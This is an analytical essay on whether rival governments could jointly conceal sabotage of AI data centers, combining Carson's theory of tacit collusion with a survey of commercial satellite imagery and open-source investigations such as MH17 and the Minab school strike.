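# Commercial satellite imagery, open-source investigators and whether rival states could jointly conceal attacks on AI infrastructure

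## Why rival governments keep each other's attacks secret

Joint secrecy, which political scientists also call collusion, occurs when two rival governments both keep quiet about an attack they know of. They seldom agree to this explicitly. Each stays silent because it fears that publicity would push it toward a wider war. For most of the twentieth century, a government hiding an attack had few outside observers to worry about. Now private companies sell detailed satellite photographs, and journalists and amateurs piece events together from pictures, phone videos and public records. There are also new targets, including data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the factories that make chips for them. Some strategists expect states to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Whether the governments involved could conceal such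 an attack depends first on why they would want to, and the fullest explanation of their motives comes from the study of ordinary wars.

One of the main examples in Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) is the air war over Korea. In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, quoted in Winter-Levy's review of the book, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019), US intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" was going on between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part and piloting more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. Later estimates are higher. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), gives 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel for the whole war, and Soviet records credit their crews with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft. Moscow hid its involvement,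 and Washington knew but said nothing, even though it could have embarrassed Moscow by disclosing it. The US government declassified the documents about half a century later.

### Carson's theory

Washington's part in that silence is harder to explain than Moscow's. Much work in international relations treats rivals as competitors over information, each hiding its own weaknesses and looking for the other's. Carson said in an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), that on this view a government that catches its rival in a secret operation should if anything expose it, to reveal the rival's weak points and speed the response. The usual explanations of wartime secrecy don't help much either. One is that states hide operations from the enemy for military advantage, but in Korea the enemy already knew. Another is that leaders hide wars from voters who would oppose them,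 which gives a leader no obvious reason to hide what the other side has done.

Carson argues that both governments hide the fighting from people who might force them to expand it. The argument starts with a limited war, a local conflict in which major powers are involved but have so far limited both where it is fought and who openly fights whom. Carson uses "large-scale escalation" to mean a war that has spread across a region or further, or one in which major powers fight each other directly, openly and in strength. Carson assumes that leaders on both sides want to avoid this, but they do not fully control whether it happens, for two reasons.

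One reason is pressure at home. Once a war has begun, leaders, elected or not, often face demands from the elite or the wider public to defend the country's interests and honor by retaliating. Carson calls the people who make these demands domestic hawks. Retaliation that satisfies the hawks in one country provokes the hawks in the other, and a small war can grow in steps that neither leader wanted to take. The other reason is that rivals misread each other's intentions and tend to assume the worst. A government that joins a local war may only mean to prop up an ally, but its opponent can't be sure that this isn't the start of something much bigger, and may act as if it is.

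Silence eases both problems. If people do not know that a rival's forces have been killing their soldiers, they cannot demand revenge, and their leader can respond in a measured way or not at all. Silence also lets each government show the other what it intends. A state that intervenes in secret shows that it cares enough to fight but is avoiding open provocation. Carson, in a passage Winter-Levy quotes, calls this "moderate resolve and moderate restraint". A rival that detects the operation and keeps it quiet shows restraint in return. But Carson told E-International Relations that exposing a breach of a war's well-known limits suggests that the exposer does not care much about those limits.

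Rival governments can keep each other's attacks secret without meeting or striking a bargain. Carson's earlier article on the Korean air war, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), uses the phrase "tacit collusion" for this. The two sides still compete for power while they collude. One drawback is that an intervener who is confident of the rival's silence may intervene more readily.

Carson borrows the terms "frontstage" and "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theater. The frontstage is what all audiences can see of a conflict, and the backstage is what only the governments involved can see. Two rivals appear to fight a limited war on the frontstage while breaking its rules backstage, where each can see what the other is doing. They hide these violations from the public in each country, especially its hawks, rather than from each other. Carson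 finds that other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention.

The secrecy therefore depends on the public seeing only what its own government chooses to show, and it can hold even when professionals know what happened. Winter-Levy complained in 2019 that Carson had said very little about the commercial satellites, smartphones and independent investigators that were already giving the public another way to see what governments were hiding.

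### Exposure, attribution and acknowledgment

An outsider who publishes a photograph of a ruined building can expose the destruction without establishing who caused it or getting a government to acknowledge an attack. Exposure is the public release, by someone other than the governments involved, of evidence that an event happened. Attribution is a finding about who caused it. Acknowledgment is a government's official statement that it carried out or suffered an attack.

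An attack on a data center can be exposed, attributed and acknowledged at different times. If one hall of a large data center burns down overnight, a satellite company might publish a picture of the blackened roof the next morning. The picture exposes the damage, but a faulty battery could also have caused it. Some months later, independent researchers might trace the fire to malicious code in the cooling system and attribute the code, rightly or wrongly, to a foreign intelligence service. Meanwhile, the victim's government might blame the battery and the attacker's government decline to comment, and perhaps neither will ever acknowledge the attack. The order can also change. The victim's own intelligence service may know the culprit within hours, long before any outsider does, and an attacker who claims the strike on the first day both attributes and acknowledges it.

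The distinction matters because the dangers in Carson's theory depend on different kinds of disclosure. Hawks need someone to retaliate against, so images of damage should move them far less if the attacker isn't identified. The risk of misreading depends more on acknowledgment, because the rival government usually knows the facts already and is watching what the other side says about them in public.

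Winter-Levy calls the difference between knowing about an act and acknowledging it crucial, partly for a legal reason. The legal scholar Alexandra Perina has argued that acts a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of state practice, from which customary international law forms. A government may therefore benefit from maintaining an open secret, an act that is widely known but officially unacknowledged.

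### The record of the theory and its limits

Carson tested the theory on the Spanish Civil War and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, each of which drew in several outside powers. Schuessler reports in Goddard's roundtable that both the outcome and the process behind it matched the theory's predictions in 12 of 16 interventions. This is a harder test than matching outcomes alone, and 12 of 16 is a respectable result. But sixteen interventions is a small sample, and historians can study only what is in the available archives. Dan Reiter, another of the reviewers, notes that governments that wanted secrecy at the time often conceal or destroy the record afterward. The surviving evidence may be thinner for newer and smaller interventions, and for those launched by authoritarian states. A covert attack by China on an American data center would probably fit all three descriptions.

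Jessica Weeks, also in Goddard's roundtable, doubts that the politics work as Carson supposes, at least in democracies. Carson's leaders weigh the national interest, while a large literature assumes that leaders care most about staying in office. An elected leader who conceals a foreign intervention risks looking passive in the face of a threat, and also dishonest if the story leaks. Carson acknowledges the first risk. One reply is that starting a very large war seldom helps a leader stay in power. Another is that a covert action need not be hidden from everyone. A closed briefing on a secret cyber reprisal can show hawkish legislators that the president is doing more than it appears. That would reassure a committee, but it is less clear how it would affect voters who have seen images of the original attack.

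Weeks also questions Carson's argument that a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret when nobody else is exposing it, because the argument doesn't explain why everyone else stays quiet. Other governments may stay quiet because they share the fear of a wider war. A company that sells satellite images, or an open-source investigator trying to build a reputation, has much less reason to keep a secret.

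Schuessler himself objects to the theory's logic. For rivals to collude, a large war must be ruinous enough that every major power wants to avoid it, and likely enough that they act with that danger in mind. Schuessler finds these two requirements hard to reconcile. If everyone can see that escalation would be a disaster, hawks who press for it should have little influence, and the two governments should be able to convince each other fairly easily that neither wants it. Carson answers by distinguishing intended from inadvertent escalation, since a chain of reprisals can produce a large war that nobody chose.

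That seems a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but it is a weaker answer to the rest of Schuessler's argument, which is that moderate stakes explain much of the secrecy. The powers in these wars cared enough to intervene but could tolerate losing. Where defeat is intolerable, leaders may come to prefer even a large war to losing, and Schuessler would not expect the same secrecy in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

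Carson also restricts the theory to limited wars in which outside powers run sustained covert campaigns and wider escalation is a plausible risk. In the interview with E-International Relations, Carson excludes peacetime covert action and isolated raids involving no other major power. Governments often keep these actions secret for other reasons, such as protecting the operation or sparing the government on whose soil it takes place.

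A single strike on a data center would differ from Carson's wars. If it came without warning between the United States and China, it would be a peacetime covert action and would be over in a night. As in those wars, though, the target would be a major power and there would be an obvious risk of escalation. The reasoning about hawks therefore seems to apply, perhaps more strongly, because the damage would be on home soil rather than in another country's war.

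The reasoning about signals applies less well to a single strike. In a long campaign, each government can learn what the other's silence means by seeing it repeated and comparing it with limits that both recognize, such as a border. After one strike there is no pattern or settled limit, so the victim's silence might mean that it is showing restraint, that it has not worked out what happened, or that it is preparing its reply. Repeated low-level sabotage would be much closer to what Carson studied, and so would strikes on data centers during an ongoing war.

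### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known argument that such sabotage is coming is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that built it and then lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a motive to disable the project before it succeeds. They might covertly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or physically wreck the data center. Because each side knows the other can do this, each should hold back from a bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that they would most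 like to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They add that the data centers for frontier work are too large, and give off too much heat, to be put underground easily.

A government that carried out such an attack would have good reason to keep it quiet. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that the attack could set off a dangerous escalation, citing the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which in their reading allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the rival's machines fail without explanation, its leaders can let the matter drop. They might not be able to if their public learned that a foreign state had destroyed equipment worth billions of dollars. MAIM does not need publicity either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that it "doesn't depend on attribution", because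 the prospect of losing the project deters a state whoever the saboteur is. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors' summary of a chapter by Karl Mueller notes that a large strike with bombs or missiles would be obvious, while a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination could stay covert. Still, Hendrycks and Khoja do not argue for secrecy. They want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and they expect norms to shift until states can defend it openly at home and abroad.

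Many critics doubt that the threat is believable. Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also calls it hard to imagine that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the tension comes from the race itself, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. Mazarr's argument is strong against a campaign big enough to end a national AI program, which would be far too big to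 hide, but weaker against a few acts of sabotage that set one project back by some months. Schuessler's point about stakes still applies to these smaller attacks, which two governments would have the best chance of concealing together. The argument for MAIM supposes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whereas the governments Carson describes kept each other's secrets in wars they could survive losing. Leaders might well stay quiet about one spoiled training run, but they would have much less to protect by keeping silent if they believed that the sabotage was about to make them lose the whole race.

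## What commercial satellites and open-source investigators can see

Satellites could photograph the damage from a fire or an explosion, or a hole in a roof, but a spoiled training run might leave nothing to see. Private companies and public space agencies now operate satellites that pass over every data center in the world, and anyone with a credit card can buy many of the pictures. How much an investigator could learn from them depends on their resolution, how often the satellites pass and what other evidence is available.

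### From state monopoly to daily coverage

Until the 1990s, governments took almost all detailed pictures from space. In the United States, a 1992 law and a 1994 presidential directive let companies launch satellites with a resolution of one meter or finer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means more detail. The IKONOS satellite was launched on September 24, 1999, and took black-and-white pictures at 80 centimeters, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS*. It could photograph the same point once every three days. *Government, media focus on commercial satellite images* (LaFleur, 2003) reported that CBS broadcast images of bomb damage in Baghdad within hours during the Iraq war. It also describes a satellite photo of two new bomber shelters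 on the island of Diego Garcia that the US Air Force would not confirm. Pictures became much more frequent in 2017, when Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, launched 136 small satellites in two batches and began photographing nearly all the world's land every day.

### The satellites in use

Planet calls these small satellites Doves. Their three-meter resolution is coarse by commercial standards, but they take pictures without anyone having to order them. If a building burns down in a place no journalist has heard of, the Doves have probably photographed the site before and after. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, Logan Williams of the investigative group Bellingcat credits this coverage with helping the team find new stories. The Doves work only where the sun is more than ten degrees above the horizon, so they miss whatever happens at night, and cloud often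 blocks the view. *Blind Spots* puts Planet's fleet at more than 200 satellites. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, counted only 97 on Planet's own tracking feed that September, so daily coverage may depend on a smaller fleet than people assume.

Finer pictures come mainly from two companies. Vantor, an American firm formerly called Maxar, has ten satellites. Vantor (2026) advertises "30 cm-class" images and up to 15 chances a day to photograph the same place, though its newest satellites have a resolution of 34 centimeters when they look straight down, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. The European company Airbus has two Pléiades Neo satellites that take 30-centimeter images and have at least one chance a day to photograph any place on Earth. Planet also runs a second fleet, SkySat, which NASA lists at 50 centimeters and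 several passes a day.

A satellite can pass over a site without photographing it. Vantor can collect about 3.5 million square kilometers of its highest-resolution imagery a day and Airbus about one million, which is a little over 2 percent and less than 1 percent of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometers of land. Customers' orders largely determine which places are photographed, so the imagery is much more useful for checking a suspected attack at a known site than for discovering one that nobody has reported. To improve coverage, Vantor plans to add 40-centimeter satellites from 2027, which it expects to allow a picture of the same place every 15 minutes, and 20-centimeter satellites from 2029.

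Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites can capture images at night and through cloud, unlike ordinary cameras, because they send out their own radar pulses and build an image from the echoes. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 76 radar satellites by July, some of them for governments, and sells images with a resolution of up to 16 centimeters (ICEYE, 2026). It designs its newest satellites to work in groups that can revisit a place in under 15 minutes, according to Defence Industry Europe's *ICEYE launches Gen4 satellite with 16 cm SAR imagery*. Radar records the shape and roughness of surfaces but not their color, so it can detect a collapsed wall well but can barely detect a scorch mark.

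Thermal satellites measure heat by day or night. SatNews (2026) reported that the British company SatVu put its HotSat-2 into commercial service in June 2026, with a resolution of 3.5 meters and video clips of up to a minute. A satellite can record secret activity without the public learning of it in time. HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the Cuban government announced that it had begun refining domestic crude, but SatVu released the picture, one of the satellite's early images, only on May 7, ten days after the announcement, in *First light, real insight* (2026).

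The European Union's Copernicus program offers its images for free. Its Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the land at 10-meter resolution every five days, around 10:30 a.m. local time, according to mission manager Gascon's *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (2025). An older third satellite adds extra passes, but the European Space Agency plans to run it only until December 31, 2026 (ESA, *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*). The two Sentinel-1 satellites carry radar with a resolution of five meters at best (eoPortal). Their planned revisit time has been six days since late June 2026 (Alaska Satellite Facility, *Sentinel-1D Data Are Available for Download at ASF DAAC*, 2026).

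Non-Western companies also supply satellite images. Duveiller (2026), in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous*, writes that countries without satellites can now get images at a resolution of 30 to 50 centimeters, refreshed every few hours. The Chinese company MizarVision published images of American bases just before and during the 2026 war with Iran. Duveiller thinks many of them may have come from Jilin-1, a Chinese constellation whose operator is aiming for a resolution under 50 centimeters and a revisit time of about ten minutes. MizarVision's software automatically counted the aircraft and identified hangars, fuel depots and radar sites. Such software matters for discovery because no newsroom has enough people to look through a daily picture of the whole planet.

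The table below adds rough prices. The Vantor prices come from LandInfo (2026), an American reseller that also lists Airbus. The prices for SkySat and Airbus's older images come from a June 2026 catalog, in SkyWatch's *Planet* and *Airbus*. The radar prices come from SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025).

| Satellites | Resolution | Revisit time | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Doves | 3 m | About a day | Annual contract |
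| Planet SkySat | 50 cm | Several passes a day | $12 per km² for a new image; minimum order $300 |
| Vantor | 30 to 34 cm | Up to 15 passes a day | $32.50 per km² for a new image; minimum about $810 |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 30 cm | About a day | $32.50 per km² for a new image, minimum $3,250; existing images from about $110 |
| ICEYE (radar) | Up to 16 cm | Under 15 minutes by design | $1,450 to $3,675 for a new scene of 5 by 5 km at 50 cm or 1 m |
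| SatVu HotSat-2 (thermal) | 3.5 m | Not published | Not published |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | Free |
| Sentinel-1 (radar) | 5 m at best | 6 days | Free |

Resellers charge extra for urgent orders and clearer skies. LandInfo also charges extra for places in high demand, where a new 30-centimeter Vantor image costs 80 percent more. Planet sells its daily images by the area a customer wants to watch, and according to its *Monitoring Credits Overview*, an image less than 18 hours old uses nine times as many credits as one more than a month old. In 2024 British public bodies could pay £150,000 to view Planet's worldwide images for a year, up to 250,000 map tiles a month.

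An amateur can therefore afford to check one address, but monitoring many is expensive. Buying a new SkySat image of each of 100 data centers every week would cost about $1.56 million a year at the minimum order price, excluding the cost of analysis. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, complained to CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive satellite imagery to be believed.

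### What one damaged building would look like

Suppose an explosion leaves a three-by-three-meter hole in the roof of a data hall that measures 200 by 50 meters. One Sentinel-2 pixel covers 10 by 10 meters, so the whole roof fills 100 pixels and the hole covers less than a tenth of one. That pixel might look slightly darker than its neighbors, but a rain shower or a new cooling unit could have the same effect.

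On a Dove image, the hole is the size of one pixel but will usually straddle two or four. An analyst who already knew where to look might notice a smudge. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, each pixel covers 0.09 square meters, so the hole fills 100 pixels, as many as the entire roof did on the free image. At the 34 centimeters of Vantor's newest satellites, it fills about 78. Either resolution is enough to show the outline of the hole and perhaps debris around it.

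Larger damage is far easier to find. If a third of the hall collapsed, the change would cover more than 30 Sentinel-2 pixels, and a plume of smoke can stretch for kilometers. Investigators therefore often use the cheap images to find where something has changed, then buy a high-resolution image to learn what it was. A small hole with no lasting fire would probably never prompt them to buy one. A repair crew could also cover the hole with a tarpaulin in an hour, which would hide it from even the sharpest satellite camera.

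Cloud is the other obstacle. If each pass has an even chance of cloud, three daily passes have an 87.5 percent chance of giving at least one clear view (1 − 0.5³). Two passes five days apart have a 75 percent chance (1 − 0.5²).

The gap between those two figures is larger than it looks, because the second takes much longer to achieve. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent pictures matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the competing accounts are still unsettled. Three daily passes fit into 72 hours. A satellite that comes every five days has only a three-in-five chance of passing in that time, and an even chance of cloud if it does, which leaves a 30 percent chance of a clear view.

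An overcast day makes the next day more likely to be overcast, so the chance of getting at least one clear image from three daily passes is somewhat less than 87.5 percent. If there are fifteen passes on one overcast day, all of them may fail. Sentinel-2's designers expected a five-day revisit time to produce cloud-free images typically every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, according to eoPortal, or one for every three to six passes. Over a cloudy country, the first view of a damaged building may well be a radar image or a phone video.

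### How investigators work

Most investigations begin by comparing images from before and after an event. CJR describes how The Washington Post did this on a large scale in spring 2026. Iran had released satellite images of what it presented as more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners, while American companies were withholding their own recent images of the region. The Post's reporters laid the Iranian images over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and over lower-resolution Copernicus images. The buildings and damage matched well enough that they judged the Iranian images genuine. In older Planet images, they also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that were not in Iran's release. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly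 acknowledged.

The time between the before and after images matters as much as their sharpness. Images from consecutive days date an event to within about 24 hours. If the earlier image is three months old, either a missile or a demolition contractor might have brought down the missing building.

Phone videos can narrow the time further once an investigator has worked out where the person filming stood, which is called geolocation. The investigator looks for features that a satellite image would also show, such as the bend of a road, the spacing of a row of pylons or the shape of a roof, and searches the map for a place where all of them line up. If two videos filmed from different places show smoke in the distance, the investigator can draw a line from each place towards the smoke and locate the fire where the lines cross.

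Investigators can use shadows to estimate the time of day an image was taken. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a ten-meter lamp post with a ten-meter shadow puts the sun at 45 degrees. The sun usually reaches a given angle twice a day, and the direction of the shadow distinguishes morning from afternoon. Because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, an error of five degrees in reading that direction typically shifts the estimate by about 20 minutes. Shadows are less useful for finding the date, since the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates each year, one on either side of the solstice. To determine the date, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the weather that day or a half-built wall that also appears in a dated satellite image.

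Smoke can help with timing too. A plume 30 kilometers long in a steady wind of 15 kilometers an hour comes from a fire that has burned for at least two hours. Chris Osieck and colleagues used more careful versions of this reasoning to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for New Lines Magazine. CJR reports that they modeled the smoke and wind with data from weather and environmental satellites, then combined the results with videos they had geolocated. They bought higher-resolution images from Airbus where they needed them.

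Radar can help catch mistakes in interpreting photographs. A wet patch or a cloud's shadow can look like scorched ground in a photograph, but neither would change a radar echo in the same way. Rubble also scatters radar pulses differently from an intact wall. Bellingcat has used a tool that compares Sentinel-1 radar data to map likely damage across Iran and the Gulf. At Sentinel-1's resolution, such a map is good at showing wrecked blocks and large buildings, but the three-meter hole would be too small to detect.

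If a weapon caused the damage, fragments may identify it. Investigators compare the curve of a fin, the layout of an engine or a part number with photographs of known weapons. They prefer several pictures of a fragment where it landed, because someone could have moved it or brought it from another site. A match establishes the type of weapon and often its manufacturer, but not who fired it, since states export weapons, copy them and capture them from one another. Someone must also be able to photograph the wreckage. Any passer-by may be able to do this on a city street, but a data-center company controls who enters its grounds.

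### What no image shows

A satellite image records roofs and open ground at one instant. It doesn't show an attacker's orders or intentions, so it can't show whether the target was the data hall or the electrical substation beside it. If a missile strikes between two satellite passes, the later image shows the hole but usually not the missile or its launcher. Images also don't show the inside of a building, so analysts can't use them to distinguish servers ruined by malicious code from working ones.

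Satellite images can disprove a false account even when they can't identify the attacker. The team of New York Times investigator Christoph Koettl used them to rebut Russia's claim that civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, were killed after Russian soldiers had left. The images could do this because the dispute was about timing, but they could not have identified the soldiers who fired. In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, Koettl writes that a satellite image "helped to determine" American responsibility for the 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. CJR reports that several outlets showed the United States had "likely" carried out the strike, which the Pentagon at first disputed. The death toll, which Koettl puts at at least 150 and CJR at 175, had to come from other evidence because a picture of the building could not establish it.

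Careful reports often use words like "likely" to mark uncertainty. Good investigators say which parts of their reasoning they have confirmed and which they have inferred, and they publish the images and coordinates so that others can repeat their analysis. They also check whether pieces of evidence are independent, since copies of the same video don't corroborate each other. Reporter Evan Hill told CJR that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis in the Post's investigation and full confidence that the Iranian pictures were real.

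These habits do not prevent every mistake. On October 17, 2023, an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Moments earlier, an Al Jazeera livestream had shown a glowing object breaking up in the sky, and Israeli and American officials cited the footage as evidence that a Palestinian rocket had failed. Four days after the blast, the Associated Press reported, based on this and other videos, that a rocket from inside Gaza had broken up and that part of it had most likely hit the hospital. The New York Times then synchronized the livestream with videos from other cameras to trace the object's path. It concluded that the object had come from Israel, exploded about two miles from the hospital and probably had nothing to do with the blast. The Times did not establish the cause of the explosion and still considered a failed Palestinian rocket plausible.

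The error was a single assumption, that two events seconds apart were one event. Outsiders took a week to find it using the same public footage. By then Jordan had already called off a summit with the American president, within hours of the explosion.

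## The case that public exposure ends joint secrecy

Outsiders can get a case wrong, as the al-Ahli reporting shows, but a government hiding an attack has to worry that one of them will get it right. Joint secrecy works only while the two governments between them control what the public learns. According to this argument, they have lost that control because private companies and ordinary people now own so many of the cameras.

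### Who decides what becomes public

Most of the people with good evidence of the air war over Korea were pilots, radar operators and intelligence analysts who worked for one of the governments involved. They would have had to break the rules to reveal it. After an attack today, Planet might photograph the site by satellite the next morning, and a passing driver might film the smoke. Neither needs a government's permission to publish.

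Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides from 2024, that new technology moves the decision to disclose from governments to companies, campaign groups and the media. Governments have tried to keep control of that decision. They ran the early public satellites, such as Landsat, themselves. A US law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, kept American companies from selling detailed images of Israel until the government relaxed the limit in July 2020. A government can also buy exclusive rights to a company's images. All of this gets harder as the number of companies grows, but governments still have some control, as when American firms withheld images of the Gulf in 2026.

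Lin-Greenberg describes two ways outsiders use this power. They check government claims, as when commercial images confirmed the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, and they reveal what no government has mentioned, such as secret bases in Africa. Either could break joint secrecy. If two governments say nothing about a wrecked data center, investigators can find the damage in satellite images. If the victim's government blames a faulty battery, they can check whether visible damage, such as a crater, is consistent with a battery fire.

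The number of outside observers also makes joint secrecy harder to keep. Two governments can collude tacitly because each can see that the other is staying quiet. They can't reach that kind of understanding with hundreds of newsrooms, satellite companies and hobbyists, and only one of these needs to publish evidence of an attack.

Private companies also investigate attacks that satellites can't photograph. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a unit of the Chinese army had been stealing data from American companies and government networks. The US government did not charge any of the unit's officers until May 2014. If a foreign state spoiled a training run with malicious code, the AI company would probably hire a firm like Mandiant to investigate. But the AI company may prefer to keep the findings private, so this kind of exposure is less certain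 than exposure through satellite images, which anyone can buy.

### Russian forces in Ukraine and flight MH17

In late February 2014, soldiers in uniforms without insignia began taking control of Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. Vladimir Putin said in March that they were local self-defense forces, then acknowledged in April that Russian servicemen had backed them. By then separatists with Russian support were seizing towns in eastern Ukraine, and Moscow denied having troops there.

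Some of the soldiers posted phone photographs on social media, and journalists and researchers matched the backgrounds to places in Ukraine. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) calls such photographs "incontrovertible proof" that Russian troops were in the region. That slightly overstates what any single photograph can prove, because it might show a volunteer. A separatist leader said that August that serving Russian soldiers were fighting in Ukraine while on leave. But investigators also identified individual armored vehicles that had crossed the border, and those were harder to explain as the work of soldiers on leave.

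On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Photographs and videos soon appeared online showing a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile launcher, traveling east through separatist territory that day on a trailer behind a white truck. Pictures taken later showed it driving under its own power through Snizhne, near the launch site. A video filmed in Luhansk early the next morning showed it back on a trailer with one of its four missiles missing.

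Eliot Higgins had started Bellingcat that week. Its volunteers worked out where each picture had been taken, which gave them the launcher's route, and then looked for images of the same vehicle from before it reached Ukraine. In June, Russians had posted videos of a military convoy heading from the Kursk area towards the border. One vehicle in the convoy was a likely match, with the same dents, paint marks and remains of a painted number. In November 2014 Bellingcat linked the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, which is based in Kursk.

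Russia offered other, conflicting explanations. Four days after the crash, its defense ministry suggested a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner, and showed satellite images of what it said were Ukrainian Buks in the area. In 2015 the company that makes the Buk agreed one of its missiles had brought the plane down, but said it had come from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Bellingcat compared the ministry's satellite images with commercial ones, including one from the day of the crash, and concluded that the ministry had misdated its own.

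A Dutch-led team of police and prosecutors later reached the same conclusion. It found in 2016 that the launcher had come from Russia and gone back there, and in May 2018 that the launcher belonged to the 53rd Brigade, three and a half years after Bellingcat had said so. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder after trying them in their absence. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025, though Moscow still denies it.

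The denial was much more widely believed inside Russia, where state media dominated the news and most people accepted the government's version. But this would not have been enough for joint secrecy. In Carson's theory, hawks in the attacked country are at least as dangerous as hawks in the attacking country, and the Kremlin had no comparable control over what the Dutch or the Ukrainians saw.

### The school in Minab

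The Minab school case moved much faster. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. An Israeli military spokesperson said they knew of no Israeli operation in the area, and US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the United States was investigating.

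The first useful evidence came from Planet's satellite images. *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026), published on March 4, reported that they showed damage to a clinic and other buildings as well as the school. The images were coarse, but three outside experts agreed about the additional points of impact. One, Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, saw "very precise targeting" of nearly every building in the compound. Older images showed that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, and Lewis suggested that American planners might never have updated their target list. He thought the United States was more likely than Israel to be responsible because of the location and the type of weapon. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*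 describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, which a single stray missile is unlikely to have caused.

On March 7 President Trump told reporters that Iran was responsible for the strike on the girls' school, because its weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever". The next day Bellingcat published an analysis of a short video from Mehr, a semiofficial Iranian news agency, and identified the missile in it as an American Tomahawk. According to *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026), Bellingcat's researchers geolocated the video, estimated the time of day from shadows, and looked for signs of editing or AI generation. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) traced the camera to a housing development across the street. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates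 US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school* reports that the Associated Press also confirmed the location.

The video shows a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school while smoke already rises from around the school, but it does not show the missile that hit the school. Bellingcat inferred that both strikes were part of one attack. Attributing the attack to the United States also depended on no other country in the war having Tomahawks. Trump suggested on March 9 that Iran might have some, but no US official offered evidence. The same day, The New York Times reported that missile fragments photographed near the school carried a Defense Department code. Hegseth replied on March 10 that open-source work was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen".

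A day later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had agreed with the outside investigators that the United States was responsible, citing officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings. Officers had drawn up the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as a military building. Lewis had guessed this a week earlier from the wall. The report came eleven days after the strike.

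Outsiders had less success finding out why nobody caught the error, because that depended on government officials who were willing to talk. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By October, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News, the nearly finished inquiry blamed overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and old imagery. Carson had predicted such leaks in the 2019 interview with E-International Relations, saying that clashes between Trump and the bureaucracy would encourage dissatisfied officials to leak and leave others less confident that Washington could keep a secret. Leaks from officials, as well as satellite imagery, can therefore expose a joint secret.

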